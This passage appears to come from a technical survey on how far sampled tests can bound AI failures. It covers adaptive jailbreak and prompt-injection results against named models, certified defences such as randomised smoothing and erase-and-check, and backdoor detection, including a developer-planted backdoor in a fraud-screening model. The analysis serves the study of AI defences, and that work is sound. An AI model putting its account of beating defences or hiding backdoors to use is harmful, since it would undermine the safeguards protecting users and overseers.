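Wu and colleagues say the bound still holds if the tester wants to know only the worst-case risk. They say the same construction shows this, but it needs a small change. With 100 independent coins, at least one environment almost certainly has the 52% rate, so a tester could guess the maximum without running any tests. Suppose instead that every environment has a 48% rate, except possibly one unknown environment with a 52% rate. The tester then has to check each one thoroughly, which again takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests.

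The square in this formula comes from failure rates near one half. When failures are rare, fewer samples are enough. If each environment has a failure rate of either zero or at least 1%, about 300 runs in each will expose a bad one with 95% probability, so 100 environments need about 30,000 runs. The number of runs still grows in proportion to $m$. If an attacker can send any 128-bit string, each string is its own environment, and $m$ is $2^{128}$.

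### When one test distribution can stand for many

Environments often overlap, and when they do, a tester can use one sample for several of them. Suppose one environment has 80% type X prompts and 20% type Y, and another has the reverse. The tester can draw a sample that is half X and half Y, then reweight the results for each environment. A failure on an X prompt counts $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times for the first environment and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times for the second.

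The reweighted average gives the right failure rate for each environment, but large weights make it noisier. The χ² divergence measures how much noise the weights can add when the tester draws from $q$ to learn about $p$:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z \frac{p(z)^2}{q(z)} - 1 .$$

For either environment in the example, this is $0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 - 1 = 0.36$. The χ²-radius $V$ of a family is the largest value across its environments when the tester chooses $q$ to make that largest value as small as possible. Here the even split is the best choice, so $V = 0.36$.

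Wu and colleagues prove that a number of samples of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to estimate the failure rate in all $m$ environments. The tester draws every sample from $q$ and computes the weighted results for each environment. Since a few large weights could distort a plain average, the tester splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages.

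| Family of environments | Best test distribution | Cost factor $1+V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two environments, 80/20 and 20/80 | Half of each kind | 1.36 |
| Two environments with no prompts in common | Half from each environment | 2 |
| Every way of using exactly half of 20 prompts (184,756 environments) | All 20 prompts equally | 2 |
| 20 environments with one prompt each | All 20 prompts equally | 20 |
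| Every 128-bit string as its own environment | All strings equally | 2¹²⁸ |

The third row shows how much overlap helps. Each of the 184,756 environments uses half of the prompts, so no weight exceeds 2. At 95% confidence, the logarithm in the formula raises the number of samples needed about fivefold compared with a single environment. With the weight limit of 2, testing them all takes roughly ten times as many samples as testing one, rather than 184,756 times as many. Wu and colleagues show that the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable even when $V$ is at most 1. In their construction, each score provides information of order $\varepsilon^2$ about which of $m$ possible models the tester has, and identifying the model takes about $\log m$ of information, so the number of scores needed grows with $\log m$.

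One test distribution can represent infinitely many environments. Suppose each test case is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and each environment draws the digits independently with its own probability of a one. Nearby probabilities give nearly the same environment, so the tester can use a finite grid of probabilities. The penalty factor for the grid is at most about 13, and for strings of length $k$ it grows only as $\sqrt{k}$.

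Sharing saves nothing in the last two rows of the table, because each environment puts all its weight on one prompt and a sample of other prompts gives no information about that one. A single test distribution works for many environments only if each environment spreads its weight over prompts that the test draws reasonably often, and an attacker who chooses the inputs doesn't have to spread weight that way.

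The χ²-radius doesn't always determine exactly how many samples a tester needs. Wu and colleagues prove that a tester who draws from a fixed $q$ needs on the order of $(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, provided that no prompt is far more likely in an environment than under $q$. They extend this to adaptive testers under a similar condition. To see why they impose it, suppose 0.1% of an environment's prompts come from a region that the tester reaches once in a billion draws. That region adds about 1,000 to the χ² divergence but can change the environment's failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Whether the lower bound holds without the condition is an open question. The region could still matter a great deal for security, because an attacker could send prompts only from there. The tester would then have to count that attacker as a separate environment.

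### Counting failures in a Boolean circuit

Testers sometimes want to know whether a model follows a rule on every input, as a calculator should. If the model could be any function, it could always fail on inputs that weren't tested. Wu and colleagues ask whether it helps to know that the model is simple.

They consider Boolean circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer from $n$ input bits using simple logic gates. A "yes" means a failure, and the tester wants to know the number of failing inputs to within $M$. Suppose the tester makes at most $T$ queries and

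$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

Then no method, however adaptive, succeeds with probability 2/3 for every circuit of a given size, even if that size is only a modest multiple of $n$.

The proof uses a fair coin toss to choose between two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs, read as binary numbers, starting at a random place. The second circuit is also small, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers. The tester's queries miss the block with probability at least 3/4. When they do, the tester sees only passes, as it would with the first circuit, so it has to give the same estimate in both cases. No number is within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of the circuits. The tester's chance of error is therefore at least 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

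For 128-bit inputs, setting $M = 0$ means the tester must distinguish a perfect circuit from one that fails on a single input, and $2^{126}$ queries (about $8.5\times10^{37}$) aren't enough. If the tester accepts an error of a million inputs, about $4\times10^{31}$ queries still aren't enough. A tester with a billion queries can't reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one that fails on $8\times10^{28}$ inputs. A billion random tests with no failures limit the number of failing inputs to about $10^{30}$, so choosing the queries more cleverly can't lower that limit much.

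The theorem covers testers who see only scores. Anyone who could read this particular circuit would notice the two fixed numbers. The theorem also concerns the worst-case circuit, and training may not produce models that hide failures in this way. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them.

They also describe a class in which testing works very well. A parity function checks whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random tests have about a 999,999 in a million chance of exposing a wrong one. So few tests are enough because failures in this class can't be rare, whereas a circuit of similar size that compares numbers can fail on a single input.

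### Fixed attacks and searches on the same systems

Worst-case theorems don't show how often real attackers find failures that fixed tests miss. Several studies have tested the same systems against both attacks prepared in advance and attackers who could search for ones that worked. The baseline in these comparisons is the prepared attacks, not ordinary user prompts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set no fixed limit on computing power and broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for most of the 12 gave attack success rates near zero. The success rate rose from about 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign. The PIGuard filter was more resistant, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time. Other attacks can exceed these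 rates. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven web-browsing agents twice on the same 1,024 tasks. The first test used prompt injections (instructions that a third party hides in material an agent reads) taken mostly from real websites, and attack success rates ranged from 0.49% to 4.00% across the agents. In the second, the attacker could revise the injections over up to 64 attempts per task, and success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

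Part of this increase comes from having more attempts. If the original injection succeeds at rate $p$ in one attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 64 independent attempts is at most $1-(1-p)^{64}$, the resampling limit given earlier. The last column of the table shows this limit.

| Agent | Original injection, one attempt | Revised injection, up to 64 attempts | Ceiling for 64 repeats of the original |
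|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, repetition alone can't explain the increase. Their one-attempt rates are based on only five or six successes each, but allowing for that raises the ceilings for repetition to no more than 56%. For the other four, the figures don't separate the effect of revising from that of repeating. Repetition alone would probably achieve a rate well below the ceiling, which assumes that all tasks are equally easy to attack. Attacks on Sonnet 5 failed on more than two thirds of the tasks, and they succeeded only 7.90% of the time when the goal was to make it change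 something, such as a file, rather than just give a wrong answer.

Expert selection makes a large difference even without feedback from the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks with 500 that an expert assembled from the same components. The report counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

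| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better than the other two models, but FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says this does not certify that they are safe. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Their attack components can also be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. By the rule of three, if 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks all failed, the share that work would be at most about 0.3%, which could still leave roughly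 300,000 working jailbreaks.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) did include adaptive search, which succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts across three models. About 50,000 fixed attempts against each of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had succeeded 0.04% and 0.17% of the time, respectively. The models' results on fixed attacks did not indicate that adaptive attacks would succeed as often as 5% of the time. The adaptive successes are compatible with Fable 5's clean result on the leaderboard, which counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in an area.

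Some reported gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks look larger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Fixed attacks had low success rates against these defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks covered only 40 of those, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable. If adaptive attacks had succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases and in none of the other 380, their success rate over all 420 would have been 4.8%.

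### Attackers with limited budgets

No real attacker has unlimited time or money, so a defence may be good enough if breaking it takes too much of either. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related view, that safety measures that work only with some probability might be enough.

Encryption also depends on attackers having limited computing power. Guessing a 128-bit key is as hopeless as guessing the one bad string among $2^{128}$. People trust such keys because cryptographers have spent decades looking for methods much faster than guessing and haven't found any for the standard ciphers. For language models, the gaps between fixed and adaptive tests show that methods much faster than random guessing already exist. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation,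 but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 is a budget claim of this kind. It assumes an attacker who assembles jailbreaks at random. The expert's jailbreaks worked 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an expert had a 26-fold advantage against the models that resisted, $14,000 of random search would correspond to about $550 of expert-guided attempts, not counting the expert's time. The expert failed 500 times against each of these models, which is some evidence that the advantage is smaller there, but those attempts reflect one person's choices.

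If the total number of attempts is limited, a tester can bound one known attacker's chance of success. Suppose the operator counts all attempts against a model and withdraws it after 10,000. The tester runs the attacker's whole search 300 times from a fresh start, with 10,000 attempts each time, for a total of 3 million attempts. If every search fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this search has at most a 1% chance of success within 10,000 attempts. The calculation is the same as for 300 clean prompts, but each trial is a whole search, so it remains valid however the search uses what it has learned.

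The limit has to apply to all users' attempts combined, since a jailbreak that one person finds for $58 may cost the next person nothing. A limit on each user wouldn't be enough if a thousand users can share their results.

The bound also has to cover attacks the tester didn't run. Rando and colleagues explain why this is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers could define the attacks on a classifier as all changes to an image below a fixed size, and automated methods could search that space well. A language model accepts almost any text, and hand-made attacks still outperformed automated ones when they wrote. To extend the bound to every attacker within the budget, a developer would need to prove that no search within that budget beats the tested one by more than a known factor.

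A search for attacks may fail because the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes an adaptive attack on that defence in which the search made no progress in most configurations. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A failed search would be stronger evidence of robustness if the same search, with the same budget, reliably found known failures in comparable systems. Even then, it would only support a claim about failures of that kind.

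A budget bound also needs a date, because attackers improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks reused from a human competition. In the paper's own tests of several Gemini and open-weight models, automated attackers still succeeded against even the most robust ones, and resistance fell significantly as the attackers became more capable. The attackers' goals were harmless actions, and the Gemini models ran without their external defences, so the results don't show how often a real attack on the full product would succeed. If a better attacking model appears next year, a developer has to repeat the 300 searches with it, because the same 10,000 attempts may then achieve more.

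## Assumptions under which samples do bound the worst input

A bound that covered every input an attacker could send would still hold if a better attacker appeared. Clean samples can support such a bound only with an assumption that connects sampled inputs to unsampled ones. Mathematicians have proved theorems from several such assumptions, some much easier to check than others.

### Added noise

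Image classifiers often change their answer when somebody alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Randomised smoothing is a defence that makes many copies of each image, adds different random noise to each copy and returns the label that most copies receive. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows exactly how much an image can be altered before that label could change.

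Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the image, and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, whose length $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The vote gives the same label for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

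In effect, the attacker moves the centre of a cloud of noisy images. The old and new clouds overlap, so a classifier that gives one label on nearly all of the old cloud must also give it on much of the new one. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that divides the images along a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, a noisy copy of the altered image receives the original label with probability at least

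$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below the radius. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible if $p$ is all we know. It works because the attacker no longer controls exactly what the classifier receives, and so can't put all the probability on one failing input.

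Testers estimate $p$ by sampling. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. The exact binomial limit for clean tests, now at 99.9% confidence, gives

$$p \ge 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993, \qquad\text{so the radius is at least } 2.46\,\sigma .$$

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes this use of the limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, as the standard method. The certified radius grows only slowly with more samples, and 100,000 agreeing copies give a radius of 3.81σ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that 100,000 runs per certified input is nonetheless usual, and proposes tests that can stop earlier.

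On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images against perturbations of length up to 0.5, and for 12% against perturbations of length up to 3. A perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The certificate therefore covers an attacker who makes small changes to a given image, but not one who sends a different image.

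A certified label can also be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a developer who plants a backdoor can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. The noisy copies would then agree on the malicious answer, while the model's average accuracy would barely change.

### Noise in language models

Gaussian noise suits numbers better than words, but some language models classify numerical data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests models that detect attacks in network traffic. The certified radius was 0.05 with σ = 0.25, so only about 58% of the noisy copies had to agree, but LLaMA3-8B still had a certified accuracy of just 20.6% on a dataset with four classes, where guessing would score 25%. After training with noise, it reached 76%. Across two models and two datasets,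 certified accuracy after this training ranged from 68% to 100%. The theorem applies to any classifier, but it certifies little unless the classifier is accurate on noisy inputs.

For text, researchers usually measure an attack by the number of words it changes. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius of $d$ words to mean that a classifier's prediction stays the same whichever $d$ words an attacker replaces.

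Another defence gets a worst-case guarantee without noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers attackers who append up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the $d$ shorter prompts left after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these shorter prompts is the original request, so if the filter catches that request on its own, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can hide it.

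With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, but the procedure needs only 21 checks. Suppose testers draw 1,000 harmful requests from a pool and a deterministic filter catches them all. They can then say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the requests in the pool could get through, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens an attacker adds to each. This bound is worst-case over suffixes but average-case over requests, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. The procedure also gives every harmless prompt 21 chances to set off a false alarm.

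In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the user's prompt from the model in each of 100,000 runs, then take a majority vote on whether to refuse. They report that when each run includes 70% of the tokens, the refusal withstands changes to 14.6 tokens on average. But their theorem doesn't follow from their proof. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a run includes none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the gap between the two labels' shares of the vote to exceed $2(1-\rho)$, whereas the theorem requires it to exceed only $1-2\rho$.

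If an attacker changes one token, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the proof requires a gap of 1.4, but the gap can't exceed 1. The required gap is this large because the changed token appears in 70% of the runs and could decide the vote in all of them. In the paper's own example, a Trojan classifier switches its answer whenever it encounters a certain token, so that token would decide the vote in every run where it appears. Even the condition as printed would allow at most seven changed tokens with 100,000 runs.

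The proof can certify even one change only if each run includes less than half of the tokens. With 10% of the tokens, it can certify up to six changes, but the model scores only 34% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 68% when each run includes 70% of the tokens. The defence cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for harmful suffixes, from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the proof, but it covers only an attack that the researchers ran.

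SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and lets the model's answers to the copies vote. Its guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix always stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it was false. The attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate never reached zero. For one combination of model, attack and type of change, the fitted success rate is

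$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead assume that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed, and they measure $k$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each model and attack. In their example, a company wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the 240 in each copy. With $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, their formula implies that the attack fails on each copy at least 93% of the time, and that a vote across ten copies stops it more than 99.99% of the time.

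But the measured success rate is an average over many suffixes. If 7% of suffixes survived every change and the others always failed, the average would be the same, but voting wouldn't help, and the defence would succeed 93% of the time, below the company's target. An attacker would look for the suffixes that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adapt the suffix to the random changes.

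A newer version, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It repairs the damaged copies before the vote, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Its theorem guarantees 95% success with ten copies if the model refuses each copy at least 89% of the time, but doesn't rule out that an attacker could find a prompt with a lower refusal rate. The paper also assumes that the refusal rate rises by at least a fixed amount $L$ for each unit of disruption, and calls $L$ a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee any rise.

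These certificates for prompts cover a choice between a few labels, such as refusing and complying. Certifying the text of an answer is harder. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that a certificate for one token assumes all earlier tokens stay the same, so an attacker can invalidate it by changing any of them. The paper studies attacks on training data, but each token of an answer also depends on the earlier ones when someone attacks the prompt.

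### An equation that the right answers obey

In some tasks, the right answer for any input follows from the right answers for random inputs. The parity functions described earlier, which check whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd, have this property. For two strings $x$ and $y$, let $x+y$ be the string with a one wherever exactly one of them has a one. Every parity function then satisfies

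$$f(x+y) = f(x)+f(y),$$

where adding two ones gives zero. Mathematicians call such functions linear.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used equations like this to test programs and correct their errors. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their method. To test a program $P$, the tester draws two random strings $x$ and $y$, runs $P$ on $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the equation. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that if the check succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then $P$ agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all inputs.

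To correct the program on an input $x$, draw a random $y$ and return

$$P(y)+P(x+y).$$

If both answers are right, the contribution of $y$ cancels, leaving $f(x)$. For any $x$, $y$ and $x+y$ are each uniformly random, so each call is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The corrected answer is therefore wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$ on every input, including one an attacker chose. For example, if a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, its corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time on any input. Repeating the correction 11 times and taking the majority lowers this bound to about 3 in 100 million.

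A sample can establish all of this. If 299 random checks all succeed, testers can say with 95% confidence that the program is within 1% of a linear function. It might be the wrong linear function, but 20 random inputs with known answers would almost certainly reveal that, as in the earlier parity example. Suppose a parity program on 128-bit strings fails on a single secret string. With the correction, an attacker who knows that string succeeds only if $y$ or $x+y$ equals it. The probability of this is about $2/2^{128}$.

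The two calls have to be separate. A program that remembered $y$ when it received $x+y$ could work out $x$ and fail on purpose.

Each call must also look like a random test input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of an addition program that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the corrector picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and has the program add the results. Repeating this and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare if the program's mistakes are scattered at random. But $x$ appears in the first call, so the correction fails if the program always gets sums with that $x$ wrong.

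The test also depends on which inputs the tester can use. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) studies strings in which exactly half the bits are ones. On the set of all strings, a 99% pass rate means the program agrees with some linear function on 99% of inputs. On this smaller set, an earlier theorem guaranteed agreement on only 50.2% of inputs at the same pass rate, barely better than guessing. The 2026 paper extends the original test to these strings, which required new mathematics.

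Goldwasser and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. In their example, the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is right on 90% of random returns, but its developer has hidden a backdoor and charges tax evaders for small changes that get a return approved, such as a different way of writing an address. For each return, the defence runs the model on several related random inputs and combines the answers, without trying to find the backdoor. Each input looks like an ordinary draw from the population, so it rarely triggers the backdoor, whichever return the attacker submits.

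The defence requires the correct labels to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. A more resource-intensive method, which produces a whole clean model, works for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Because the assumption is about the correct labels, the authority doesn't have to trust anything about the model. The defence guarantees an answer that is accurate on average and nearly the same with or without a backdoor, but the answer may still be wrong for a particular return.

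A language model that does arithmetic could use self-correction, as long as each call is a fresh conversation. No equation of this kind is known for harmful answers. To use one, a tester would have to split any request into random requests whose answers determine how the model should answer the original. Adding random words to a jailbreak doesn't do this, because the result is still a jailbreak.

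### A limited class of functions

A hidden failure is easier to find when the model must come from a restricted class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that flag every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any single number but can't flag a number and pass a larger one.

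Learning theory uses the VC dimension to bound average errors. If a function belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$, some method can predict its value on a new random input from $m-1$ random examples with an error rate of at most $d/m$. This doesn't bound the error on an input that an attacker chooses.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, use such predictions to detect a backdoor when someone triggers it. In their game, an attacker who knows the defender's method picks a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. A random input from that distribution then becomes the trigger. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or the second function with the trigger, with equal probability,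 and has to say which.

The defender takes random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the function's own answer, the input is probably the trigger. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the other inputs on which the two functions disagree. A single prediction can still be wrong, so the defender repeats it with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

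In the proof, each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, and the defender wins with probability at least about $1-15d\varepsilon$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 99.985% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also show that no defender can do much better, so detection is reliable for the whole class only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

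The trigger must be random. If the attacker knows it before choosing either function, the defense can fail even for a class with a VC dimension of only 1, such as the functions that return yes on exactly one string. The attacker can make the original function return yes only on the trigger, and the backdoored one return yes only on some other random string. In both cases, the defender receives a function that returns yes on one random string, together with an unrelated string on which it returns no. The defender can't tell the two cases apart any better than by guessing at random.

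The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who picks a convenient trigger, such as an input on which the model already behaves oddly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that they assume the reverse, that the attacker chooses the input but nature determines the correct labels.

Modern language models are probably far too flexible for the theorem to help. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a dimension of 10 billion, winning 99% of the time would require $\varepsilon$ below about $7\times10^{-14}$, and each sample would need 3 trillion inputs. Training may keep models within a much smaller class, but a developer would have to specify that class and prove that the model belongs to it, because a clean test can't show that it does.

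Computing time is another obstacle, because the general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast method works for all circuits of reasonable size, even if the defender can read the circuit. But for small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, a defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

### A regular tail

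A pass/fail count treats all prompts that pass alike, although the model might fail on one of them once in a thousand tries and on another once in a billion. If testers can estimate each prompt's failure probability, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer, they can extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the sample to rarer and riskier ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes this approach, and Wu and Hilton have also worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs.

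The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. Give each prompt a risk score $s$, such as the logarithm of its odds of failure, and choose a high threshold $u$. For a wide range of distributions, the scores above the threshold approximately follow

$$\Pr[s>u+y \mid s>u] \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

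where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail falls off. (For $\xi=0$, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$.) The approximation becomes exact as the threshold rises, but the theorem doesn't say whether the testers' threshold is high enough.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have failure odds above one in a million, and the testers estimate that $\beta=1$. They want to know the failure odds of the riskiest prompt in a million.

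| Shape $\xi$ | Failure probability that one prompt in a million exceeds |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.008% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% |

With 50 scores above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, so the data could easily fit all three rows. The forecast ranges from a minor risk to a near-certain failure, though a larger sample would narrow it.

Testers can check such a forecast by fitting the tail to 1,000 prompts, predicting the worst result among 100,000, and then running those 100,000. Feng and colleagues' best-of-N estimator, described earlier, passed a related check on repeated attempts. Success supports the forecast over the range tested, but trusting the forecast beyond that range is a matter of judgement.

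The method covers an attacker who draws many more prompts from the tested source. If that source is an automated attack, the forecast can also cover the same attack with a larger budget. It doesn't cover a new kind of attack or a planted trigger. A model that fails only on one secret string scores low on every other input, so the failure can't be predicted from the tail of those scores.

### A prior that contains the truth

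*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories about how the world works, one of which has to be true. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The system assigns each theory a prior probability before seeing any data, then uses Bayes' rule to compute posterior probabilities from the data. A guardrail blocks an action if some sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm.

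When data are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior probability of the true theory provably approaches 1. To judge an action in a given situation, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the probability of harm predicted by this cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer needs further assumptions to know when the guarantee begins to hold.

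A second theorem covers data that are neither independent nor identically distributed. It uses the same kind of betting argument as tests that remain valid when people check the results early. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability, however long the system runs. The guardrail can therefore keep a set of plausible theories that, with the same probability, always includes the true one.

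To build the set, rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its own probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and in every situation,

$$\text{true probability of harm} \;\le\; \text{highest probability of harm in the set}.$$

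This is a worst-case bound because it holds in every situation, including those an attacker has chosen. For 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior probability, $\alpha$ has to be below about $5\times10^{-303}$. The guardrail would then have to account for almost any theory that the data haven't practically ruled out.

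For the system that fails on one secret 128-bit string, suppose the list contains a theory for each string, under which the system fails only on that string, and one theory under which it never fails. If $\alpha$ is small enough to guarantee that the true theory stays in the set, then the theories about all the other untested strings stay in it too, because they have the same probability. The guardrail then blocks every untested string, since there is no evidence about which of them causes the failure. With a larger $\alpha$, the guardrail may drop the true theory and allow the string that causes the failure.

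Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose between ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the run. Each run lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions and overestimated the risk of safer ones.

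No amount of data can show that the list of theories includes the true one. Poor predictions can reveal that every theory on the list is wrong, but two theories may predict the same data and have different implications about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory. If tampering with the records counts as harm, a guardrail that keeps both theories may still prevent the first case of tampering.

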